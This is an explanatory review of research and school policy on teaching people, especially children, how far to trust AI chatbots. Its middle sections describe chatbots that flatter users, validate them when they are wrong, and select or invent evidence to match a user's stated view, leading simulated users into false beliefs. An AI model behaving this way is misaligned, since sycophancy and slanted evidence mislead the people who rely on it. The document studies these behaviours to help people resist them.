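*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) still found a good deal of sycophancy in a model that had no instructions to flatter. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who consulted a measurably sycophantic model made more accurate choices where there was a right answer. Someone who learned to ignore such a model altogether would lose that benefit.

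### A banner about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live chat with 2,610 adults. Everybody discussed a real quarrel with the same sycophantic chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. For three of the four groups, a banner stayed above the chat throughout:

- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
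- The sycophancy banner told people that the chatbot was AI and that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The harms banner added that this had been shown to damage relationships and well-being.

The table compares each group with people who saw no banner, in standard deviations.

| | Basic banner | Sycophancy banner | Harms banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
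| Trust in its competence | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| How far in the right people felt | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two warnings made people think slightly less of the chatbot. None of the changes in the last two rows was statistically significant, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

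The results are less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. The drop in how far people felt in the right was not statistically significant, but it was nearly as large as the significant drop in how objective the chatbot seemed. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They could not do so for how far people felt in the right, where the data allow an improvement of up to 0.19 for the sycophancy banner and 0.20 for the harms banner. For making amends, they could rule out such an improvement for the harms banner but narrowly could not for the sycophancy banner.

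Even on the hopeful reading, the banners appear to have a weak effect. Judging from the published margin of error, sycophancy in the earlier live chat made people feel more in the right by about 0.6 standard deviations. A banner that reduced this by 0.09 standard deviations would undo about a seventh of the effect, and one that reduced it by 0.20 would undo about a third.

### A warning about persuasion

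Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they make honest mistakes, and that they may have motives other than giving accurate information. The warning added that LLMs "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", for instance by emphasising one side of an issue.

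In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Participants gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

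The warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, although the second result just missed statistical significance. In the second experiment, another group was also told which way the chatbot would argue. The reduction for that group was 3.5 points, so the extra information made little difference. From the combined results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

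The 48% figure depends on how one combines the results. Without a warning, people moved 8.4 points on average, and simply pooling the raw differences gives a reduction of 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The 48% comes from calculating a percentage reduction for each topic and style of argument, then averaging these with more weight on the more precise estimates. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the chatbot was also pushing them towards milder answers. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either calculation suggests.

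A similar American experiment supports the general result. Showing participants a message about political bias in LLMs before a short conversation with ChatGPT reduced persuasion by 28%.

### Why the warnings may have differed

The results on trust conflict less than they seem to, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about the chatbot they had just used, while Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general. Someone can become wary of one chatbot without changing their mind about other AI systems.

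The results on influence are harder to reconcile. People may resist when they know that somebody else wants to change their mind, as with the political chatbot, which had an outside agenda. They would have no such reason to resist praise from the sycophantic chatbot, which offered them a better view of themselves.

Perhaps people simply heed warnings when it suits them. The political chatbot opposed most people's views, so the warning gave them a reason to keep those views. The sycophantic chatbot told people they had behaved well, so heeding the banner meant giving up a pleasant belief about themselves. If people were heeding warnings selectively, the political warning may not have made anyone a better judge of arguments.

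A good test would be to warn people about a chatbot that agrees with their politics. Marvel and Ju (2026) come close with their research on inoculation, which means warning people about a manipulative technique before they meet it. Ibrahim and colleagues report that, in this research, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. This suggests that what matters is whether the chatbot agrees with the user, rather than whether the subject is political or personal. Flattery can affect people's self-image in political conversations too. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed subjects like gun control and immigration with sycophantic chatbots.

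But self-image can't explain every failed warning. In two experiments with 1,223 people, inoculation lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. The pattern was much the same as with the banners, although this article was not about the reader. Debunking the misinformation afterwards did reduce its influence.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation, that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot while flattery works through their feelings. Their warning banners did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people preferred a sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood. Older research on flattery between people found that it still influences people who know it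 is insincere.

However, emotion alone doesn't make a warning ineffective. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning's effect didn't vary significantly across topics and styles of argument, including the emotional appeals about housing. These appeals are quite different from sympathy after a quarrel, so the explanation may still be right about sympathy.

Some of the contrast may also come from measurement. Orchinik and Rand asked for people's views before and after the conversation, which let them detect a shift of two points. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single question, asked only afterwards, about how far in the right people felt. Answers to such a question vary a lot to begin with, so a small effect is harder to see. The warnings were also worded differently. The political warning mentioned manipulation, while the banners said only that the chatbot might agree too much. In the advertising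 research described earlier, children also responded to a warning about manipulation but not to one about commercial intent.

Neither experiment could detect whether people trusted AI too little, because every chatbot in them was flattering or persuading people, so more resistance always counted as an improvement. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

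### Lessons and practice

A longer lesson reduced persuasion in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, but it seems to have made people more resistant to good causes as well as bad ones. Some of the 274 adults in the experiment spent about 15 minutes playing the part of an LLM in training. They predicted words, imitated model answers and chose the replies that would earn a higher reward. They also generated persuasive messages about losing weight. The others watched a video on the history of AI.

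Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular reason, or recommended a "featured" hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role play, although the margin of error runs from 4% to 65%. They were lower in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so in the terms used earlier, this looks more like a rise in c than in d′.

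The amounts show some signs of better judgement. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had done the role play offered more to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). But these comparisons involve few people, and everyone knew that no real money would change hands. AI literacy scores did not predict whether people resisted, so a higher score would not show that a lesson had protected anyone.

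In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people to prevent sycophancy by changing their prompts. Sixty adults, with an average age of 50, ranked items for imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, and then gave a final answer. Their first lists of six items each contained about two that experts had left out. The chatbot tended to give worse advice to people whose first lists were worse.

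Everyone then watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Half got general tips about prompts, while the other half learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. After the specific training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a wrong item at exactly the same rank as the user had. But it repeated users' wrong items about as often as before, and the final answers of people who got this training were no more accurate than those of people who got the general tips.

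Even the improvement is uncertain. Before the training, the chatbot's order had matched the users' order more closely in the group that got the specific advice, so the similarity had more room to fall. Koyuturk and colleagues also note that repetition may not be flattery. An LLM tends to reuse what is already in the conversation, so a wrong item is more likely to come up again once a user has listed it.

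A simpler habit that may help is turning statements into questions. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask don't tell* that this makes models less sycophantic. A pupil could ask "Does this essay answer the question?" instead of saying that it does. This is easy to teach and doesn't require the pupil to notice flattery, which people are bad at. In *Invisible saboteurs* by Bo and colleagues (2025), most of the 24 novices did not notice that a chatbot was excessively sycophantic, and participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions when using it.

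### A perfect reasoner can still go wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they used a mathematical model to test whether flattery could mislead a perfect reasoner. The user in their model is Bayesian, meaning she gives each belief a probability and revises it exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given her assumptions about the source.

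Suppose she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, picked at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Because vaccines are safe, each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
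3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

A naive user assumes that every report is an honest random pick, so each one multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favor of the conclusion it supports. If she starts at even odds, hearing 12 more reports of danger than of safety makes her 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, since 1.5 to the power of 12 gives odds of about 130 to 1.

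Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often this happened. It almost never happened with an honest chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because that chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user expressed first.

Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence helps but doesn't solve the problem. If an always sycophantic chatbot reports only true evidence, it can still support a user who says vaccines are dangerous unless both pieces of evidence point to safety, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. So 64% of its reports point to danger, compared with 40% from an honest chatbot. When she says vaccines are safe, only 16% of its reports point to danger. Everything she hears is true, but the chatbot's selection of evidence strengthens whichever view she already leans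 towards.

The researchers then gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works. She didn't know how often the chatbot was sycophantic, but she could estimate this from how often it agreed with her. This protected her a great deal. If the chatbot was sycophantic most of the time, she soon noticed and discounted its reports. But one that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies still misled her more often than an honest one did. She was also more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

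Her remaining risk is small. If her picture of the chatbot is correct, she should be right about 99 times in 100 when she is 99% sure. So if she starts from even odds, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. Still, the model supports teaching about sycophancy more than the paper's title implies.

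Real people may benefit less from this knowledge. The paper describes two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept believing what the chatbots told them.

The user in the model also has nobody else to ask. If she works out that the chatbot is highly sycophantic, she stops believing it, but her belief that vaccines are safe stays near 50%. Similarly, a child who recognises flattery still needs a better source to find out what is true.

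### What might be different for children

The political warning may help children less than it helped adults. It may have worked by helping adults keep opinions they already had, and a twelve-year-old may have no opinion on housing policy. The warning was also a dense paragraph that many younger children could not read.

Flattery may be a greater danger for adolescents. Chandra and colleagues compare it to co-rumination, in which teenage friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. A chatbot is available for this at any hour. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to AI instead of a person about something serious. In one of their own experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on how right people thought they were if they had a positive attitude to AI. Similarly, the French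 pupils who liked AI most were the worst at judging its answers.

Younger children might respond better than adults to a warning about motives, since children in the guessing game described earlier lost trust fastest in partners who misled them on purpose. But such a warning might also make them reject good advice, and the experiments with adults can't show how likely that is.

### Laws that rely on labels

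Lawmakers are already considering labels to protect minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on AI companions and minors. They argue that such proposals are based on the assumption that a label can help users resist a chatbot's influence.

For adults, the evidence is against this assumption when the label says only that something comes from AI. The basic banner had no detectable effect. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people put less trust in advice they thought came from AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found the same for messages about public policy. The messages shifted people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human author made no significant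 difference, although about 95% of those shown a label believed it.

A label could still help children understand that they are talking to an AI system. Adults who sign up to chat with one presumably know this, but a young child may not. In one study, children aged eight to ten felt less close to a robot when it was open about being a machine, which suggests that such openness can matter. A law could reasonably require labels, as long as nobody relies on them to protect children from flattery.

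The New York bill goes further than a label, since its title refers to prohibiting features considered unsafe for minors. Such rules don't depend on a child reading a banner and acting on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask questions about a quarrel before taking sides, and Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

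## What schools and parents are doing now, and how much of it has been tested

Schools have started teaching pupils about AI's mistakes before trials have shown which lessons work. Gecker and Bynum (2026) report in *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* that 37 US states have published official guidance on AI for schools. Other authorities have written a shared curriculum, given pupils an AI app designed for learning, or stopped them from using generative AI at school for a year.

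### The map demonstration

At a training session in Charleston, South Carolina, in summer 2026, teachers and principals watched an instructor ask an AI tool for a map of the world. It labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs an organisation that helps schools write AI policies, recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to "over trust these tools". Gecker and Bynum's story about the session includes no results from pupils.

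The demonstration is quick, and nobody needs to be an expert to see the errors. It might also make children check more, as hearing plainly false statements about zebras did in the experiment by Orticio and colleagues. But most teenagers probably already know that AI makes mistakes. All the students in the American summer course knew this, and nearly half still accepted a chatbot's answer without checking it.

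The errors on the map also differ from the ones that pupils miss. If a chatbot writes that Mali became independent in 1962 instead of 1960, the sentence looks just like the correct one. A pupil who has learned to look for gibberish will find none, and might even take the clean text as a sign that the answer is correct. The map may therefore raise pupils' response criterion (c) without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′).

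Demonstrations like this also go out of date. A teacher who repeats it with a better image generator may get a perfect map, and pupils could conclude that AI no longer makes mistakes. Showing a saved copy of the bad map avoids this, but pupils who try the same request at home may decide that the teacher's warnings no longer apply. The Estonian lesson's warning about maths has also gone out of date.

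A teacher could get more out of the map by also asking the tool to list Africa's countries in writing and having pupils check both against an atlas. If the list is right and the map is wrong, pupils see that a tool can be reliable at one task and unreliable at another. The class could then use a reference book to look for a single wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph about Mali, which would give them practice at finding an error that isn't obvious. This version of the lesson would also need testing.

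Charleston's own course for pupils goes further than the map by showing how a chatbot can invent studies for a research paper and telling pupils to "always verify" facts from generative AI. This advice is hard to follow, and some students in the American summer course still handed in false citations after a lesson about them.

An official in Utah suggests telling younger children that a program or a robot can lie, just as people can. This is easy to understand but inaccurate, since a hallucination involves no intention to deceive. It may also encourage too much distrust, given how children in the guessing game reacted to deliberate deceit.

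### What the international framework asks of pupils

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission published the final version of their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools on 18 June 2026. It has 19 competences, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. The one closest to calibrated trust is to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected".

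OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out three levels of this skill, each with a classroom activity:

- **Basic:** Pupils understand why they should verify AI outputs and how to do it. They compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has taught.
- **Intermediate:** Pupils check outputs against trusted sources. They plan a tourist's visit to their home town and find out whether AI recommendations for local restaurants are outdated, inaccurate or invented.
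- **Advanced:** Pupils justify accepting, revising or rejecting an output. They check different AI accounts of a historical event against other sources and argue for the one they would use.

This is a better goal than suspicion because it recognises that accepting an answer can be the right decision. The activities also have pupils check real answers and give them something to check against, which is roughly the approach the classroom studies support. The three levels don't cover how to decide which answers to check. Pupils will soon tire of checking everything, but if they check only what looks odd, they will miss errors that are fluently written.

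The framework also covers flattery and persuasion. Older pupils study screenshots of chatbots for features that may keep people using them, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies. Screenshots can teach pupils to name flattery, but they can't show how a reply changes when the user gives a different opinion. The experiments with adults suggest that people can know about flattery and still be influenced by it.

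Another competence is describing AI without human terms, so pupils discuss why "AI thinks" is misleading. This may correct a real misconception, but the teenagers in Shanghai who already saw chatbots as machines sometimes trusted them because they were machines.

The framework drew on feedback from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, according to the official announcement, also called *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026). Such a consultation can show that teachers find the framework clear and usable, but not that pupils who follow it judge answers better. The OECD plans to test related skills in 2029 in PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds, according to the AILit Framework's *Shaping Future Success*.

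### Estonia's national programme

Estonia has gone furthest in putting AI into schools. Euronews (2026) reports that the country's AI Leap programme aims to train 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers over two years and to prevent "lazy AI use". About 20,000 students took part in the first year, and the programme reached 99% of upper secondary schools, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

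Students get a learning app, and those who tried it early liked that it asked them questions instead of giving them answers. The app opened to all students in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used it each week, according to Apolitical, a site about government. These weekly users were fewer than one in five of the students in the programme.

Later feedback was less positive. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report OpenAI published in November, reports that 182 people rated the app 3.07 out of 5 on average. OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT to schools, acknowledges in the report that accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto.

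Apolitical expected findings from a trial of the app later in 2026, but OpenAI's November report had no results on learning. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported the same month that the programme was meanwhile expanding across general and vocational schools.

Good results on learning would not show whether students know how far to trust AI. If the app mostly asks questions, students may get little practice at judging the confident wrong answers they will meet in ordinary chatbots at home.

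### The Stanford review

There are many studies of AI in schools, but few can show the effects of AI or of teaching about it. In a November 2026 update to their review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University judged that 52 of 1,686 papers provided strong causal evidence.

More than 52 papers tested cause and effect. Of the 868 papers in the latest round, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, and 32 of those met the standard. The other 20 of the 52 came from the previous review. The reviewers warn that they may have missed relevant work because an LLM did much of the first screening and most of the papers were preprints. The 52 do not include the Estonian and French lesson studies described earlier.

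Most of the 52 studies test what happens when students or teachers use AI. Students generally did better when they used it to understand material than when they used it to produce their work, but neither use helped consistently. Most of the new studies involved college students, and only five of the studies on students took place in American schools.

None of the 52 studies tests a lesson in judging AI answers. The nearest is an experiment by Islam and colleagues with 42 American undergraduates. Students who had to answer for themselves before consulting AI rated it as less credible than students who could use it freely did. Ratings from students who had to verify its outputs did not differ significantly from those of the free users. A lower rating may reflect better judgement or only more suspicion, and the rating alone can't distinguish the two.

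The review therefore contains more about whether pupils should use AI for schoolwork than about how to teach them to doubt it. American school districts have been arguing about the first question.

### New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI on 2 September 2026. Both had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release and then softened their position during 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

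New York City's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children up to eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. Up to 50,000 high-school students may use approved tools in five pilots, supervised by a trained teacher (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). In one pilot, students examine AI outputs for bias and reasoning. The moratorium has exceptions for career courses, pupils with disabilities and pupils learning English, and teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

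Los Angeles blocked generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Before that, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking lessons in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive.

Neither policy has to stop schools from teaching about AI. Pupils can do many of the framework's activities without using AI themselves, since a teacher can print a chatbot's answers for the class to check. New York City requires high-school students to complete two 45-minute modules on how AI works, privacy, bias and appropriate use, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The city wants students to think critically about AI before they begin to rely on it, but for many the modules will come too late, since most American 13- to 15-year-olds have already used a chatbot. The two modules together are also shorter than the French workshop,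 and the city's description doesn't mention practice at telling right answers from wrong ones.

New York has promised a report with recommendations in April 2027, but its plan will make the effects hard to measure. The moratorium covers every younger grade, so the city will have no similar pupils of its own to compare them with. High schools apply for the pilots, and those that apply may already differ from the rest. If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery, which would be fair and create a proper comparison group.

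### Early supervised use or delay

People who favour delay worry about more than misplaced trust. New York's mayor argues that children need human connection and should work through hard problems themselves. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University, quoted by Education Week, says that AI's effects on students are largely untested. She also raises concerns about privacy, although she prefers school or community rules to district-wide ones. Another expert in the same article thinks restrictions can push companies to remove harmful features.

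Estonia is cautious about younger children too. The chief operations officer of its AI Leap programme told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme is waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, because it doesn't expect pupils that age to have the necessary critical thinking skills yet.

The main argument for early supervised use is that children will use chatbots anyway. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that schools can control AI on campus but not at home. In the OpenAI report, 79% of 5,000 European students aged 13 to 19 said they had used AI for homework or assignments, but only 47% said anyone had shown them how. A school ban doesn't narrow this gap unless the school also provides lessons.

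Trials with pupils about as old as those in the highest grades New York restricts partly support both sides. Walker and colleagues describe one with 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8, in which an AI tutor did not improve overall results on a later test. In another, 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone used an AI tutor in pairs, working towards objectives their teachers had set, and gained about 0.26 standard deviations in maths. This shows that supervised use can work, though pupils who started out stronger gained more. Neither trial measured whether pupils could spot errors.

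Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that in the OECD's PISA data, scores were lower where pupils had AI write their essays, unless lessons had taught them to check its output. This correlation is only weak evidence that such lessons help, because schools that teach checking may well be better in other ways.

Delaying children's use of chatbots is easier to defend than delaying lessons about them. Children as young as five take a machine's accuracy into account, and Ugandan pupils aged 10 to 12 learned to judge claims about health treatments. This suggests that primary pupils can learn this kind of critical thinking, though they may still need an adult to choose the examples and tell them which answers were wrong. None of the evidence so far compares children who started supervised use early with similar children who started later, so nobody can say which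 group becomes better at judging how far to trust chatbots.

### What parents are told to do

Parents have to deal with the AI use that schools can't control. *Helping kids question what AI tells them*, a tip sheet from the American research institute Brookings, suggests activities for children aged 10 to 14. In one, parent and child ask a chatbot a factual question, then find at least one credible source that confirms the answer. The sheet also tells parents to remind children to check at least three other reliable sources before they use or act on information from AI. It attributes this practice to schools that are rigorous about misinformation but cites no trial of it.

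Checking every answer against three sources is too much to ask of a child. The child would usually find no error, and most children would give up and might then check nothing. It would make more sense to require three sources only for questions where a mistake could do harm.

The suggested questions are how photosynthesis works, how to find the area of a trapezoid, and whether it snowed in Boston last week. A current chatbot will almost certainly get the first two right, so a family that tries only those may end up trusting it more on every subject. The snow question is more useful, because the answer depends on whether the chatbot can look up recent information. Parents could add a question about something obscure that the family knows well, such as the history of their own street.

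Brookings also suggests asking children what they would do if two chatbots disagreed. They would have good reason to check, since at least one answer must be wrong or incomplete. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train different models on much of the same text and the models can make the same mistakes.

Another tip is to notice when children quote AI as fact or dismiss a parent who corrects them. But sometimes the chatbot is right and the parent is wrong. If they look up the answer together, the child learns that checking can confirm what a chatbot said as well as disprove it. The parent may learn something too, as parents in Bihar seem to have done from their children's classes. Schools that teach about AI could encourage this by sending home a few chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, for families to check.

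## How to measure whether teaching worked

After a lesson on AI, a school can ask pupils how much they trust chatbots, test how well they judge digital sources, or record which chatbot answers they accept. These measures can give different results for the same lesson. The most important result is whether pupils have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′) without becoming too ready to accept or reject answers in general (c). Only a record of which answers they accept and reject measures this directly.

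### Asking pupils how much they trust AI

Ragone and colleagues designed the K-AI Trust Questionnaire for children aged 9 to 11. It has nine questions, each with five possible answers. Some are about whether smart systems are safe, useful and capable of mistakes, and whether the child would rely on a computer for help. Others are about personal data, or whether the child would trust the systems more after finding out how they work.

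The researchers tested the questionnaire at one Italian primary school. They first gave 289 children a trust questionnaire adapted from one for adults, but it worked poorly. Then 85 of the children answered an early version of the new questionnaire after spending a few minutes asking ChatGPT maths questions aloud. A largely overlapping group of 85 later answered the final version.

Children answered the questions fairly consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72 (0.70 is a common minimum). But the data didn't fit well with the idea that all the questions measure one thing, trust. Answers to the question about asking permission to use personal data were almost unrelated to answers to the others. Dropping it and another weak question raised alpha to 0.76. The paper sometimes describes the final version as having nine questions and sometimes seven.

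The content of the questionnaire is a bigger problem for anyone evaluating a lesson. Children get a higher trust score if they say they would trust AI more after learning how it works, even though they may trust it little now. A lesson on chatbot errors would probably change children's answers about whether AI makes mistakes, even if they still could not spot one. The average score was 3.03 out of 5, and Ragone and colleagues conclude that the children neither overtrusted nor distrusted AI. A middling score cannot show this, because it does not measure whether the children believed the right answers. The researchers recommend adding trust games or observation, since children may give the answers they think adults want.

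The French workshop study shows that a questionnaire may reveal little about behaviour. Before the science problems, pupils answered 24 questions about their attitudes to generative AI, including how far they trusted it and how useful they found it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports a correlation of 0.01 between these answers and pupils' final scores. With 116 pupils, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.19, but even that would account for less than 4% of the variation in scores. The answers did not reliably predict how pupils handled prompts and replies either. The earlier French study's finding that enthusiasts were worse at judging prompts therefore looks less secure.

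Pupils who were better at telling good prompts from poor ones tended to score higher. Each extra point of d′, which measures this ability, went with about 1.8 more marks out of 20. The workshop changed pupils' behaviour more clearly than their questionnaire answers, so a school that relied on the questionnaire would have seen little effect. However, nobody had validated the questionnaire for this age group, and a better one might predict scores more accurately.

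### PISA 2029

The largest performance test in preparation is part of the OECD's PISA assessment, which adds a different subject to reading, mathematics and science in each round. The added subject in 2029 will be Media and AI Literacy (MAIL). ACER, the Australian organisation running the assessment, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy* puts the field trial in 2028, a year before the main survey.

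OECD's *First Draft PISA 2029 Technical Standards* (2026) describes a two-hour computer test covering all four subjects, followed by a 35-minute questionnaire. Most countries would need at least 6,300 students from 170 schools. The slides *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment* allot an hour of testing to media and AI literacy.

The draft framework by Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, divides MAIL into five competences:

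- reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly
- accessing and using digital content and tools
- analysing and evaluating content
- participating and collaborating
- creating content

The framework's expert group recommends spending a quarter of the test time on analysing and evaluating, which would be 15 minutes in an hour-long test. Only some of the content would come from AI.

Some tasks will be short, such as deciding whether an image is an advert or AI-generated. Longer tasks will use simulated websites, chats and AI tools. In the worked example, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends them a news story to verify. The student searches a simulated web, reads other pages, and reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with links to the evidence.

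Having students verify a story is a much better test than asking them whether they check sources. Students can also get credit for confirming a true story, provided the test includes enough true ones. The mix of true and false material will matter a good deal because the framework repeatedly calls for scepticism. However, the manager in the example tells students to verify the story, so the task shows whether they can check a claim when asked, but not whether they would do so unprompted when doing homework alone.

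PISA will not show which lessons work, because it tests students only once and countries that teach AI literacy differ from others in many ways. Researchers also cannot use its unpublished questions in a trial, because the OECD keeps them confidential. The OECD published the main results of PISA 2025 in September 2026 but plans to release the full results of that round's digital subject in May 2027 (OECD, 2026). On the same schedule, full results from the Media and AI Literacy (MAIL) assessment in PISA 2029 would arrive in 2031.

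ICILS, an international study of computer and information literacy, may provide an earlier comparison. The IEA (2025), which runs the study, says the 2028 round will include AI tasks for 13- and 14-year-olds in every participating country.

### Accepting, rejecting and checking

Researchers can test behaviour by saving real chatbot answers, having experts mark them, and asking pupils which ones they accept. The test needs both right and wrong answers, since the results of *The Decision to Verify* suggest that a test with only one kind would mostly measure how trusting people are. It should include some right answers that sound surprising and some wrong ones that sound dull and sensible.

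Researchers should report overtrust and undertrust separately, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does in an experiment on AI advice. The total number of correct decisions can stay the same even if one falls and the other rises.

The number of answers each pupil judges also matters. Suppose a pupil would accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in the long run, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. With four answers of each kind, the standard error of that pupil's estimate is about 0.95, which makes it nearly useless. With ten of each, the standard error is still 0.6. Such a test can compare large groups of pupils, but a teacher should not use it to grade a child.

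A test measures d′ efficiently when half of the chatbot's answers are wrong. But pupils may notice that the chatbot is unusually bad and become more cautious than they would be at home. A second set of answers, with one in ten wrong, would show whether their caution suits a more typical system. Pupils also need a way to say "I would rather work it out myself", a preference the Estonian test counted as distrust.

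Records of what pupils do can show how they reached a decision. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes tasks that make this possible. In one, people summarise a science article with an AI system that may get it wrong, and they can catch errors by reading the article. In another, they plan a trip to Copenhagen with an AI system that may give outdated details, which they need to check by searching the web. A researcher can see who opens the article or the search engine, and when.

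Researchers can learn more by comparing how often pupils check wrong AI answers with how often they check right ones, and by seeing whether checking changes their decisions, than by counting checks alone. A pupil who checks everything would get the top score on a simple count.

Final answers can also be a misleading measure. Zheng and colleagues found that in 66 of their 315 quiz conversations, students followed correct guidance from ChatGPT and still got the answer wrong. Someone looking only at the quiz results might conclude that these students had ignored good advice or accepted bad advice.

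### Confidence and accuracy

People can accept an answer without being certain of it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 812 people in which access to AI advice sharply raised confidence while lowering the share of correct answers by 16 to 18 percentage points. A test that doesn't measure confidence would miss part of that harm.

Older pupils can say how likely they think each chatbot answer is to be right, from 0% to 100%. The Brier score then compares each estimate with the truth:

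Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Each estimate is scored as (p − o)², where p is the pupil's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, written as a decimal, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A pupil who is 90% sure of an answer scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Pupils get the best average score by reporting how sure they really are.

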